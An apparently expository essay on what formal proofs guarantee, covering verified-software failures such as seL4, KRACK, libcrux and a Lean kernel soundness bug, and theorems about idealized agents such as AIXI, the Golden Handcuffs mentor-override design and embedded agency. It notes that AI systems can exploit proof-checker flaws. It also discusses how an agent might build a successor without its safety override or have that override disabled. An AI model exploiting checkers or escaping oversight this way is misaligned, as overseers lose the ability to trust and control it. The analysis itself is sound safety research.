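The developers of the seL4 kernel report that nobody has found a functional defect in its 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. The kernel has been in continuous use since then, and the developers now run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. They also report small defects in every unverified part of the versions that have proofs, including the start-up code and the assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, and further defects in versions without a proof, such as the one for several processor cores. These are the developers' own figures, but the comparison is useful because all this code belongs to one project with one set of standards.

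The proof also has a weaker part that its users might not expect. It assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the seL4 developers justify this by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. They drew up the list of conditions themselves, and the proof checker cannot verify that it is complete, so they write that "you have to trust us" on this point.

"No functional defect" means that the code has never departed from its specification. Users in a Hacker News discussion, *The SeL4 Microkernel*, describe a case in which the kernel overwrote a message it had just created. They say that the specification allowed this and that the developers had to amend both the code and the proof. This is only a forum account, and the users disagreed about how serious the fault was. If it is accurate, the developers' claim of no functional defect is still true, even though anyone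 who lost a message would have called the fault a defect.

The Spectre attack, announced in 2018, exploits the way modern processors guess what a program will do next and start the work early. Small differences in timing then reveal secret data. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes Spectre as a violation of the confidentiality that seL4's developers had proved. The theorem is still true, because its model leaves out timing. Böhme also argues that people often recognize a property as necessary only after an attacker has exploited its absence. A gap openly listed among the assumptions can still turn out to be much more dangerous than expected.

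### The attack on WPA2

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had long since proved both main parts of WPA2 secure. The first is a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. The second is the method that encrypts data with this key. For each packet, it combines the key with a number called a nonce, and it is secure only if it never uses the same nonce twice with the same key.

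The attacker stops the device's last handshake message from reaching the access point. The access point receives no reply, so it resends its previous message. When the device receives that message again, it reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to its starting value. It then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, which can let the attacker read them.

Both theorems were true, but neither covered how the handshake and the encryption worked together, which is where the fault lay. The handshake proof established that an attacker cannot learn the key, and in this attack nobody does. The encryption proof assumed that nonces do not repeat. Researchers later analysed the two parts together, in a model where attackers can exploit repeated nonces. They found the attack in this model and proved that certain countermeasures prevent it.

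*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, defends the original proofs. It compares a proof to smoothing one area of an adhesive sheet so that the next person can look for bubbles elsewhere. This works only if people know exactly where the smooth area ends, and Galois admits that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" because the actual theorem sounds less interesting.

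### Why security proofs in cryptography are conditional

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticized the term "provable security" for years. A typical security theorem in cryptography states that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The scheme is therefore secure if the problem is hard, but nobody has proved that such problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many clever people have tried and failed to solve them. Koblitz and Menezes object that some proofs rely on contrived problems that hardly anyone has studied. In a few cases the problem just restates the task of breaking the scheme, so the proof is essentially circular.

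Even if the problem is hard, the theorem may guarantee very little. Suppose solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the proof converts any attack into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and a wealthy attacker can carry out that many. Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers often choose key lengths without accounting for this loss.

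Koblitz and Menezes found that an alarming number of published security proofs were wrong, including some by prominent researchers. Other proofs were right but used a definition of security that left out attacks such as measuring how long a computation takes. A proof can do harm if designers remove features it does not need, because those features may have protected against attacks outside the definition. Koblitz and Menezes do not oppose proofs, but they would like cryptographers to stop using the phrase "provable security". Böhme draws on their work to describe how formal guarantees fail.

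### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen publishes libcrux, a cryptographic library that it promotes as formally verified. On 5 February 2026 another company, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. In one, a 32-bit counter could wrap round to zero, which made the program reuse nonces. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked it on GitHub, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen replied publicly that no bugs had been found in the verified code. In that reply, it discussed two vulnerabilities and said both were outside the verified code, one in a fallback routine and one in an "unverified wrapper".

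Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* responded with three faults in the verified part. They concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. It compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder:

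$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. Adding 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software writes that the specification differs from the standard on every input, which is a slight exaggeration. For d = 11, which the strongest version of ML-KEM uses, the results match on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. For the smaller values of d in the standard, they never match.

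The second fault was a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption. As with the first fault, the code that users run was correct and only the specification was wrong. The third fault was in a proof, which wrongly stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. According to Symbolic Software, all three went unnoticed because the default settings made the proof checker accept the relevant files without checking them, although Cryspen's documentation listed those files as verified.

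Cryspen made its statement before Symbolic Software published these findings, and the statement may be literally true, since none of the three faults makes the code give a wrong answer. But the specification requires a different answer from the correct one the code gives, so Cryspen cannot have had a complete proof that this code met its specification. Symbolic Software sells security services and writes angrily, which is a reason to be cautious about its account of the quarrel, but the errors in the specification are arithmetic, so anyone can check them.

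### A fault below the proof and a fault in the checker

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the tester, an agent running Anthropic's AI model Claude, would not know about the proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs.

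It found no memory faults in the proved code and two faults elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program may then write far more data than the reserved space can hold. The same overflow defeats the small proof about x + 1. The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which has no proofs. A 156-byte file can be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the parser crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

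The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Lean prevents most memory faults by design, and Claude credited the language in its own assessment. Fuzzing also detects mainly crashes and similar visible failures, so it would not have detected a program that decompressed a file incorrectly without any visible failure. The theorem about compressing and decompressing applies only to files that lean-zip itself produced, and an attacker would send files made some other way.

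The more worrying fault was in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof. On 25 July 2026, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, appeared online. The kernel accepted it, and so did a second, independently written checker. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that the proof exploited a flaw that let the kernel accept false statements, even 0 = 1. Someone had to construct the false proof deliberately, so an honest user would be very unlikely to trigger the flaw by accident. Lean's developers had a fix available on 29 July, and Brossard advised people who rely on Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs.

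### Where the faults were

The table sorts the faults by question and counts each fault once, although some raise more than one question. For example, the WPA2 fault could also be seen as a flaw in the handshake's specification, which did not require the device to install each key only once.

| Question | Faults one can count | Number | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the proof right? | IronFleet's tools (3), the false statement in libcrux, the Lean kernel | 5 | Flawed proofs in cryptography |
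| Is the specification what we want? | IronFleet, Chapar, libcrux (2) | 4 | The overwritten message in seL4; definitions of security that leave out attacks |
| Does the model fit the system? | CompCert's front end (6) and processor description (2), the shim layers (11), the Lean runtime, lean-zip's parser | 21 | seL4's start-up code, hardware and compiler assumptions; Spectre; faults outside libcrux's verified code |
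| Does the model fit its surroundings? | WPA2's repeated nonces | 1 | Attackers who can solve the supposedly hard problem |

The last two rows depend on what one counts as part of the system. A shim layer is part of the system, but most of its bugs appeared when the network, the disk or a user did something the programmer had not expected. The investigators also chose where to look, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how likely a new verified system is to fail in a particular way.

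In these 31 cases, proved code never violated a theorem that a working checker had checked. This is partly true by definition, since a correct proof rules out such violations. But the evidence also shows that the proofs covered the parts where programmers usually make serious mistakes. Every other compiler that Yang and colleagues tested had middle-end bugs, and every unverified distributed system in the comparison had protocol bugs. Most of the remaining faults were where proved code meets something else. Fonseca and colleagues studied systems in which the code at this boundary was typically only a few hundred lines, so it was practical to test it thoroughly. Their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

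When people apply a theorem about an idealized agent to a trained network, no part of the network has been proved correct, so there is no short stretch of code between proved and unproved parts to test.

Engineers can also extend a proof to cover more of the system, as CompCert's developer did. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, recommends continuing until a single proof covers both the software and the processor. People then no longer have to trust the description of the processor's instructions, because a serious mistake in it would make the combined proof fail. Such a proof could have exposed the error in CompCert's description of the PowerPC. It would still stop where the machine meets its users and the physical world, as any proof always will.

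### What cheap proofs change

AI systems now write many program proofs, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought would be too long and boring for anyone to produce or read. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on cryptographic code that companies already use. Klaus and colleagues translated the code into Lean and gave some of the proofs to AI provers. One prover, Aleph, proved two theorems about limits on a function's output. The provers were good at routine reasoning, such as splitting a problem into cases, but people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Klaus and colleagues admit that the sample is small, and they expect AI to take over more of the work.

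Aleph's two theorems concern a function that determines how far one round of a cryptographic check shrinks the problem. One theorem shows that the result never exceeds a set maximum, and the other that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. Neither shows that the function returns the right value, and a function that always returned 0 would satisfy both.

Even a narrow theorem can be useful because, as Chlipala points out, proving almost anything about a program rules out the most common security holes. For a program meant to find the shortest route through a network, one could prove that it returns the shortest route, or only that every point it lists is in the network. Both theorems would be false if an attacker could take control of the program through a memory fault, so proving either one rules that out. This reasoning depends on the proof covering the code that actually runs,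 as the Lean runtime shows.

AI-written proofs largely answer the 1979 objection about length and boredom. An AI can also redo a proof whenever the specification changes, even if that is every day, although someone still has to decide what the new specification should be. But AI-written proofs make the objection about taking the word "VERIFIED" on faith more serious. Klaus and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI output could not compromise the soundness of their proofs, because the Lean kernel checks every one. Two months later the kernel accepted a false proof. Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying "This is going to keep happening." De Moura's reason was that AI systems are very good at exploiting this kind of flaw. A checker reliable enough for honest mathematicians may be inadequate for a system that searches for anything the checker will accept.

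The argument that a specification and a program should have independent origins still applies when proofs are easy to produce, and independence may then be harder to achieve. Symbolic Software could recognize the errors in Cryspen's specification because there was a published standard and correct code to compare it with. If one AI model writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make the same mistake in all three, and the proof checker will not detect it.

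## Reading the theorem: what it promises, under which assumptions and at what scale

The WPA2 protocol failed even though both security theorems about it were true, because neither covered the interaction between its two parts. A true theorem about agents can likewise guarantee less than readers expect. Its technical definition of a word such as "optimal" may be far weaker than the ordinary meaning, or its bound may be too loose to matter at any scale people will reach. Readers can check for both problems in the theorem's statement and proof before asking whether the result transfers to a learned system.

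### What "optimal" means for AIXI

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence in this sense. AIXI's prediction of the reward it will get by following its own policy also converges to the true value.

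The convergence result covers only the actions AIXI takes. As Leike explains, an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. It can correctly predict that its routine will keep earning a reward of 0.3 per step and never find out that another routine would earn 0.9.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that an unlucky choice of universal prior can make this permanent. Take any computable policy, for example "do nothing". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, and that pays zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. They then build a new prior that favours ν:

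$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ξ is an ordinary universal mixture, the weighted combination of all computable environments. The new mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is also universal. Under the new mixture, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), slightly less than ε. If the policy is to do nothing and ε = 0.01, AIXI does nothing as long as doing nothing has an expected value above 0.01.

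Experience cannot correct this, because the environments ν and ξ give identical predictions until the agent departs from the policy, so no observation before then shifts weight from one to the other. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly but keeps to a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

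Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that the universal computers behind two priors be able to simulate each other with short programs, but a dogmatic prior can meet this requirement. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic computer needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the normal one, and the simulation in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which computer to treat as normal. Pure prediction does not have this problem, because a different universal computer changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant.

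Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result about Pareto optimality does not favor any policy over another. Suppose someone claims that policy B beats policy A. After some history, the two policies first choose different actions. Some computable environment produces exactly this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better there, so B does not do at least as well as A in every environment. Even a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal, because the specification is too weak, just as the test of being in order was too weak to rule out the empty list.

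The intelligence score has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of universal prior. For any computable policy, a prior can be chosen that brings its score as close as one likes to the top. AIXI can score close to zero if the measure uses a different prior from AIXI's own. It is guaranteed the top score only when the two priors are the same, and then only by definition.

Even the definition of value contains a choice that affects the result. Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The standard definition counts the missing rewards as zero, as if the agent had died. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument for this reading and consider it equally natural to treat the gap as total ignorance. In one of their examples,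 a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, a risky action gives 2 but ends the environment half the time, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. If the probabilities are instead rescaled to ignore the possibility of an ending, as is common in prediction, the risky action has a value of 2 and becomes the optimal choice.

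### Why exploring everything is fatal

AIXI explores too little to correct the faults in its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. An agent using this method periodically picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by the hypothesis's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true.

Agents that explore enough can achieve *asymptotic optimality*. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero in every computable environment, with probability 1. The weak version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent, Inq, that achieves the strong version if it looks only a bounded distance ahead, although Leike and Hutter had listed that version as impossible. Neither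 version depends on the choice of universal computer.

The definition compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*. In a trap where every action earns nothing, the best possible value is zero and the agent attains it, so it counts as optimal even if its own actions led it into the trap.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this outcome is hard to avoid. They assume that no course of action in the real environment yields near-maximal rewards forever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either bring the event about or reach a point after which recognizable opportunities for it stop recurring. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because anything with normal powers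 in the real world can destroy itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent presses a certain button ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another environment is identical to the real one until the eleventh press, then gives the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, and nothing in the agent's history distinguishes it from the real one. The agent would therefore never press the button an eleventh time there either, and would stay far below the best possible value for ever. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is optimal in every computable environment. So the agent must keep pressing the button, and by the same argument it must keep trying every computable plan in every situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

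AIXI can avoid this because it may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another may give 1 from some unknown step onwards or may never give any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, and give the example of one of them who wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough but never tried it.

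### Learning from a mentor

An agent has to explore enough to correct the mistakes in its prior, but if it explores everything, it eventually tries something fatal. Several designs therefore leave exploration to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy that people already trust.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an agent that considers the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fraction β of its belief, and then plans for the worst of them. They proved that the probability of this agent ever causing a given kind of unprecedented event itself is at most

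$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, its weight is around $10^{-301}$, so β would have to be extraordinarily close to 1. Cohen and Hutter answer that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise this weight in practice.

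Their performance result holds only in the limit. Theorists usually measure performance over a finite time by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with some benchmark. Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Traps make a general sublinear bound against the best policy impossible, because an agent that doesn't know its environment may make a fatal choice at the first step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves sublinear regret for a narrower class of environments that still includes irreversible mistakes. The agent can ask a mentor for help, with a frequency that also shrinks to zero, and it transfers what it learns between similar states.

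### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Golden Handcuffs, an agent design from April 2026, has a finite performance bound and a safety theorem for very general environments. The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes hypotheses under which the reward can fall to −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. Once the agent has a long record of good rewards, its beliefs assign any novel plan some risk of −L and little prospect of improvement.

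The agent usually picks the action with the highest expected value, as AIXI does. As a safety override, a mentor takes over if the best expected value falls to −1 or below. The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn. A period of mentor control for learning begins at step t with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of t.

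Theorem 1 is about performance. At each of the first T steps, take the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, or zero if it doesn't, and square it. The expected sum of these squares is at most

$$6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}+\frac{4b\,(L+2)^2}{p^2}\,T^{2/3}+\frac{H}{4}\,T^{2/3}\ln T+12H^2(L+1)^2\,T^{1/3}+8bH^3L(L+1)^2$$

Here H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and b = $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The comparison includes every mentor that the agent picks with probability at least p when it hands over control. Every term grows more slowly than T, so the average shrinks to zero. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's present position, so damage that the agent has already done and no mentor could repair does not count as a loss.

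Theorem 5 and its Corollary 6 are about safety. Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the history of actions and percepts, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. By Corollary 6, there is a constant C such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimizing part of the agent never takes an action that triggers E until a mentor has triggered it. The designers of a system do not need to write E down or even think of it, which addresses Smith's complaint that no specification can list everything. It is enough that a short description exists.

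### How the safety proof works

Theorem 5 uses the *stopping probability* of a history, which is the probability that a universal computer, running a program of random bits, halts after reading exactly that history. It is relatively high when a short program can single out the present moment, for example as the first time a valve is fully open.

1. Among the agent's hypotheses are some that combine an ordinary environment with a second program, which reads the history and does nothing until it halts. When it halts, the reward becomes −L for ever.
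2. Until then, such a hypothesis gives the same predictions as the ordinary environment, so the evidence never counts against it.
3. The agent therefore assigns the outcome "−L for ever" a probability of at least the stopping probability times a fixed constant. The constant is $2^{-|i|}$, where |i| is the length of the program that runs the other two side by side.
4. If this outcome has probability q, the best expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough to push it below −1 and trigger the override.
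5. The same calculation applies to each action before the agent takes it. When the optimizing part is in control, its chosen action has a value above −1, so it can't be one that would raise the stopping probability to the critical level.

Corollary 6 follows because "halt the first time that E occurs" is a program only slightly longer than the one that recognizes E. The protection weakens if mentors have triggered E many times, because a program then needs extra bits to single out the next occurrence. The agent may eventually trigger E itself.

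The dogmatic prior and the theorem about fatal exploration both use an environment that imitates the real one until something new happens, then changes completely. With the dogmatic prior, the risk of such a change keeps the agent in a useless routine, while in Golden Handcuffs it keeps the agent away from catastrophe. The safety proof does not apply to a system that does not consider such hypotheses.

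### Which assumption does which work

The two theorems depend on different assumptions, which only becomes clear from the proofs.

| Assumption | Performance (Theorem 1) | Safety (Corollary 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the exact best action under its prior | Needed | Needed |
| The prior covers all computable environments | Any mixture that includes the true environment is enough | Needed |
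| The true environment is among the hypotheses (realizability) | Needed | Not needed |
| True rewards are never negative | Needed | Not needed |
| No mentor ever causes the event | Not needed | Needed to rule the event out |
| A short program can recognize the event from the history | Not needed | Needed |

The safety proof does not require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. It uses only the prior and the history, so it holds whatever environment produced that history. But realizability still matters for whether the agent is useful. If it holds, the expected number of steps with the override on is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a 1,000-bit environment, this is about 69 million steps. If the true environment is missing, there is no such limit, and the mentors might have to do everything.

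The designers list several limitations. The agent is not computable, and even with a prior restricted to events that a program can recognize quickly, the resulting algorithm would be very slow. They hope that neural networks approximate this kind of prior well enough to build on, which is a separate empirical claim. The agent also cannot tell good unprecedented events from bad ones. A result that requires more skill than any mentor has would be unprecedented, so the agent may never achieve it.

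The designers also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the mentors never causing a bad event. They say this assumption needs more study, because each mentor takes over in a situation that other policies have created. A pilot who would never crash an aircraft they had flown since takeoff might still crash one that somebody else has put into a dive. The agent might also build a successor without the override, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

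The theorem also requires that a short program can recognize E. A short program may be enough to recognize "the valve is fully open" if a sensor reports it. But a program would need to contain a great deal of biology to recognize from camera images and network messages that an action has just made a pandemic inevitable.

### Putting in numbers

Each squared shortfall in Theorem 1 is at most 1, so the sum over T steps can't exceed T, and nobody needs a theorem to know this. The theorem adds information only when its bound is smaller than T. For the first term alone, this requires

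$$6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3} < T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T > 216\,(L+1)^6$$

With L = 1,000, T has to exceed about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, which would take an agent almost 7,000 years at a billion steps per second. The term with $p^2$ is larger still. Even with a single mentor (p = 1) and a true environment of only 1,000 bits, that term falls below T only after about 2 × 10²⁸ steps.

An L of 1,000 also provides very little safety, because it is slightly less than 2¹⁰ and so covers only events for which K(E) + C is below ten. Nobody has calculated C, which depends on the choice of universal computer and includes the length of the program that runs two others side by side. That program alone may well take up all ten bits. For an event with a 100-bit description, L would have to be at least 2¹⁰⁰ even if C were zero, and the performance bound would then be uninformative until about 10¹⁸³ steps. Each additional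 bit in the description doubles the required L and multiplies the required number of steps by 64.

The claim that the frequency with which the agent consults its mentors tends to zero also depends on scale. With γ = 0.99, each step around step one million has a 1% chance of starting a learning period that lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors are in control most of the time. Around step one billion, they still act on roughly a quarter of the steps.

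### Vacuous bounds

A bound is *vacuous* if it is true but no tighter than what people knew without the theorem. At any feasible scale, Theorem 1's bound is vacuous for values of L large enough to be interesting. The agent could still perform well. It might match its mentors from the beginning, and it would probably do fairly well because they control most of its early steps. The bound is only an upper limit, and a better proof might tighten the generous estimates used to derive it. Unlike Theorem 1, Corollary 6 holds at every step and not just in the long run, but it requires an enormous L.

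Other safety theorems have similar problems. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes an agent that avoids irreparable mistakes without a mentor by declining to act when an input is too unfamiliar. The agent's regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The paper therefore describes the bound as most meaningful in low dimensions, whereas a camera image has millions of dimensions.

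Vacuous bounds can improve, as research on neural networks shows. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate on new data from the same source as its training data. Classical bounds were vacuous, meaning that the limit was no lower than 100%, unless there were roughly as many training examples as parameters, and large networks have far more parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found that even the more refined bounds of the time were vacuous for real networks. They then obtained useful bounds for networks with millions of parameters using a method called PAC-Bayes. This method penalizes a trained network according to how improbable it was under a prior fixed in advance. Their theorem applies to stochastic networks, whose parameters vary at random around the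 trained values.

Later work extended this approach to large language models, with a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies it to models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. The description has to cover only the changes this training made to an existing model, but the bound is tight only if those changes fit into very few parameters. AIXI uses the same kind of simplicity weighting, but here the weighting is only part of calculating the bound, and the theorem holds whether or not the network itself reasons with it.

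A theorem can also be about a compressed version of the product. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some bounds for large language models such as Llama 2 apply to compressed or lower-precision versions and may not hold for the originals. A company that deploys the original would be relying on a theorem about a different network, much like the buyers of VIPER.

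## Checking whether the agent in the theorem could exist inside the world

The safety theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent holds no matter which environment produced the agent's history, but it assumes that the agent keeps computing its policy as defined and that nothing in the environment can rewrite its memory or disable its mentor override. Most theorems about agents make the same assumption because they use the dualistic model, in which the agent is separate from its environment.

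Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to contrast this model with real life. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent has no fixed inputs and outputs, is smaller than its world, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has an equally good theory of embedded agents.

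### A world model that has to include its owner

An agent that models its world in full detail must also model itself in full detail. That self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might still know a short, exact description of the world, such as the laws of physics and the starting conditions. But it could work out very few of the consequences, whereas Bayesian theory assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. An agent that doesn't know what its hypotheses imply can't tell which of them an observation supports.

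Unlimited memory would not remove every difficulty. Even with it, nobody could accurately map an unfinished road if the builders were going to look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

These problems undermine the assumption of realizability. One guarantee holds even if every hypothesis is false: a Bayesian predictor's total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight w by at most log₂(1/w). But the agent's beliefs may never settle, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can be badly wrong.

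For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%, and starts with equal belief in both. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 12 ahead, the agent is over 99% sure of the 60% hypothesis, and when tails are 12 ahead, it is equally sure of the 40% hypothesis. A fair coin will keep producing both leads forever, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis. Its total log loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis, but this doesn't help if it has to act on its belief about which way the coin is biased.

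The optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant write that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without it. The assumption fails if the world contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses.

### Why a faster computer would not be enough

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI is much bigger than the world it learns about, so it never faces certain problems that every embedded agent has to solve. AIXI also cannot run on any computer, but they accept that a model nobody can run may still explain systems that people can run. A closer approximation to AIXI would weigh hypotheses and plan better, but it would not answer their objection, because it would still plan as if it stood outside the world.

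Even choosing between two actions becomes difficult for an agent that can reason about its own program. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, this agent takes the $5, because it finds a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

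1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem states that a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

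More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid. An agent that sometimes acts at random can learn what each action leads to, but only when the action is unpredictable. For example, a security guard's one random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire a guard known to steal.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent that passes up $10 to show that theorists cannot yet define what it means for an embedded agent to choose the best action. A theorem about "optimal" choices therefore has no settled meaning for an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to pass up the $10.

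### Agents that their environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation between agent and environment in two stages. They began by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the policy it actually gets. They then let the environment run the code as well, so that the agent has only as much computing time as its surroundings provide. The value of the agent's history becomes

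$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, $\rho$ is the designers' model of the universe, u is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight. The formula contains no actions or percepts, so the designers choose only the initial program, $\pi_1$, from all programs up to a certain length. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the world is a grid of simple cells, and the utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives collisions with stray moving patterns. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. Once the program starts running, the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear.

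An environment that contains the agent's code can also treat two agents differently even if they behave identically. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments of this kind. Agents such as Inq can be asymptotically optimal only because their environments' responses depend solely on their actions. Engineered systems could face a similar situation, since an operator may shut down one version of a system and keep another that behaves the same.

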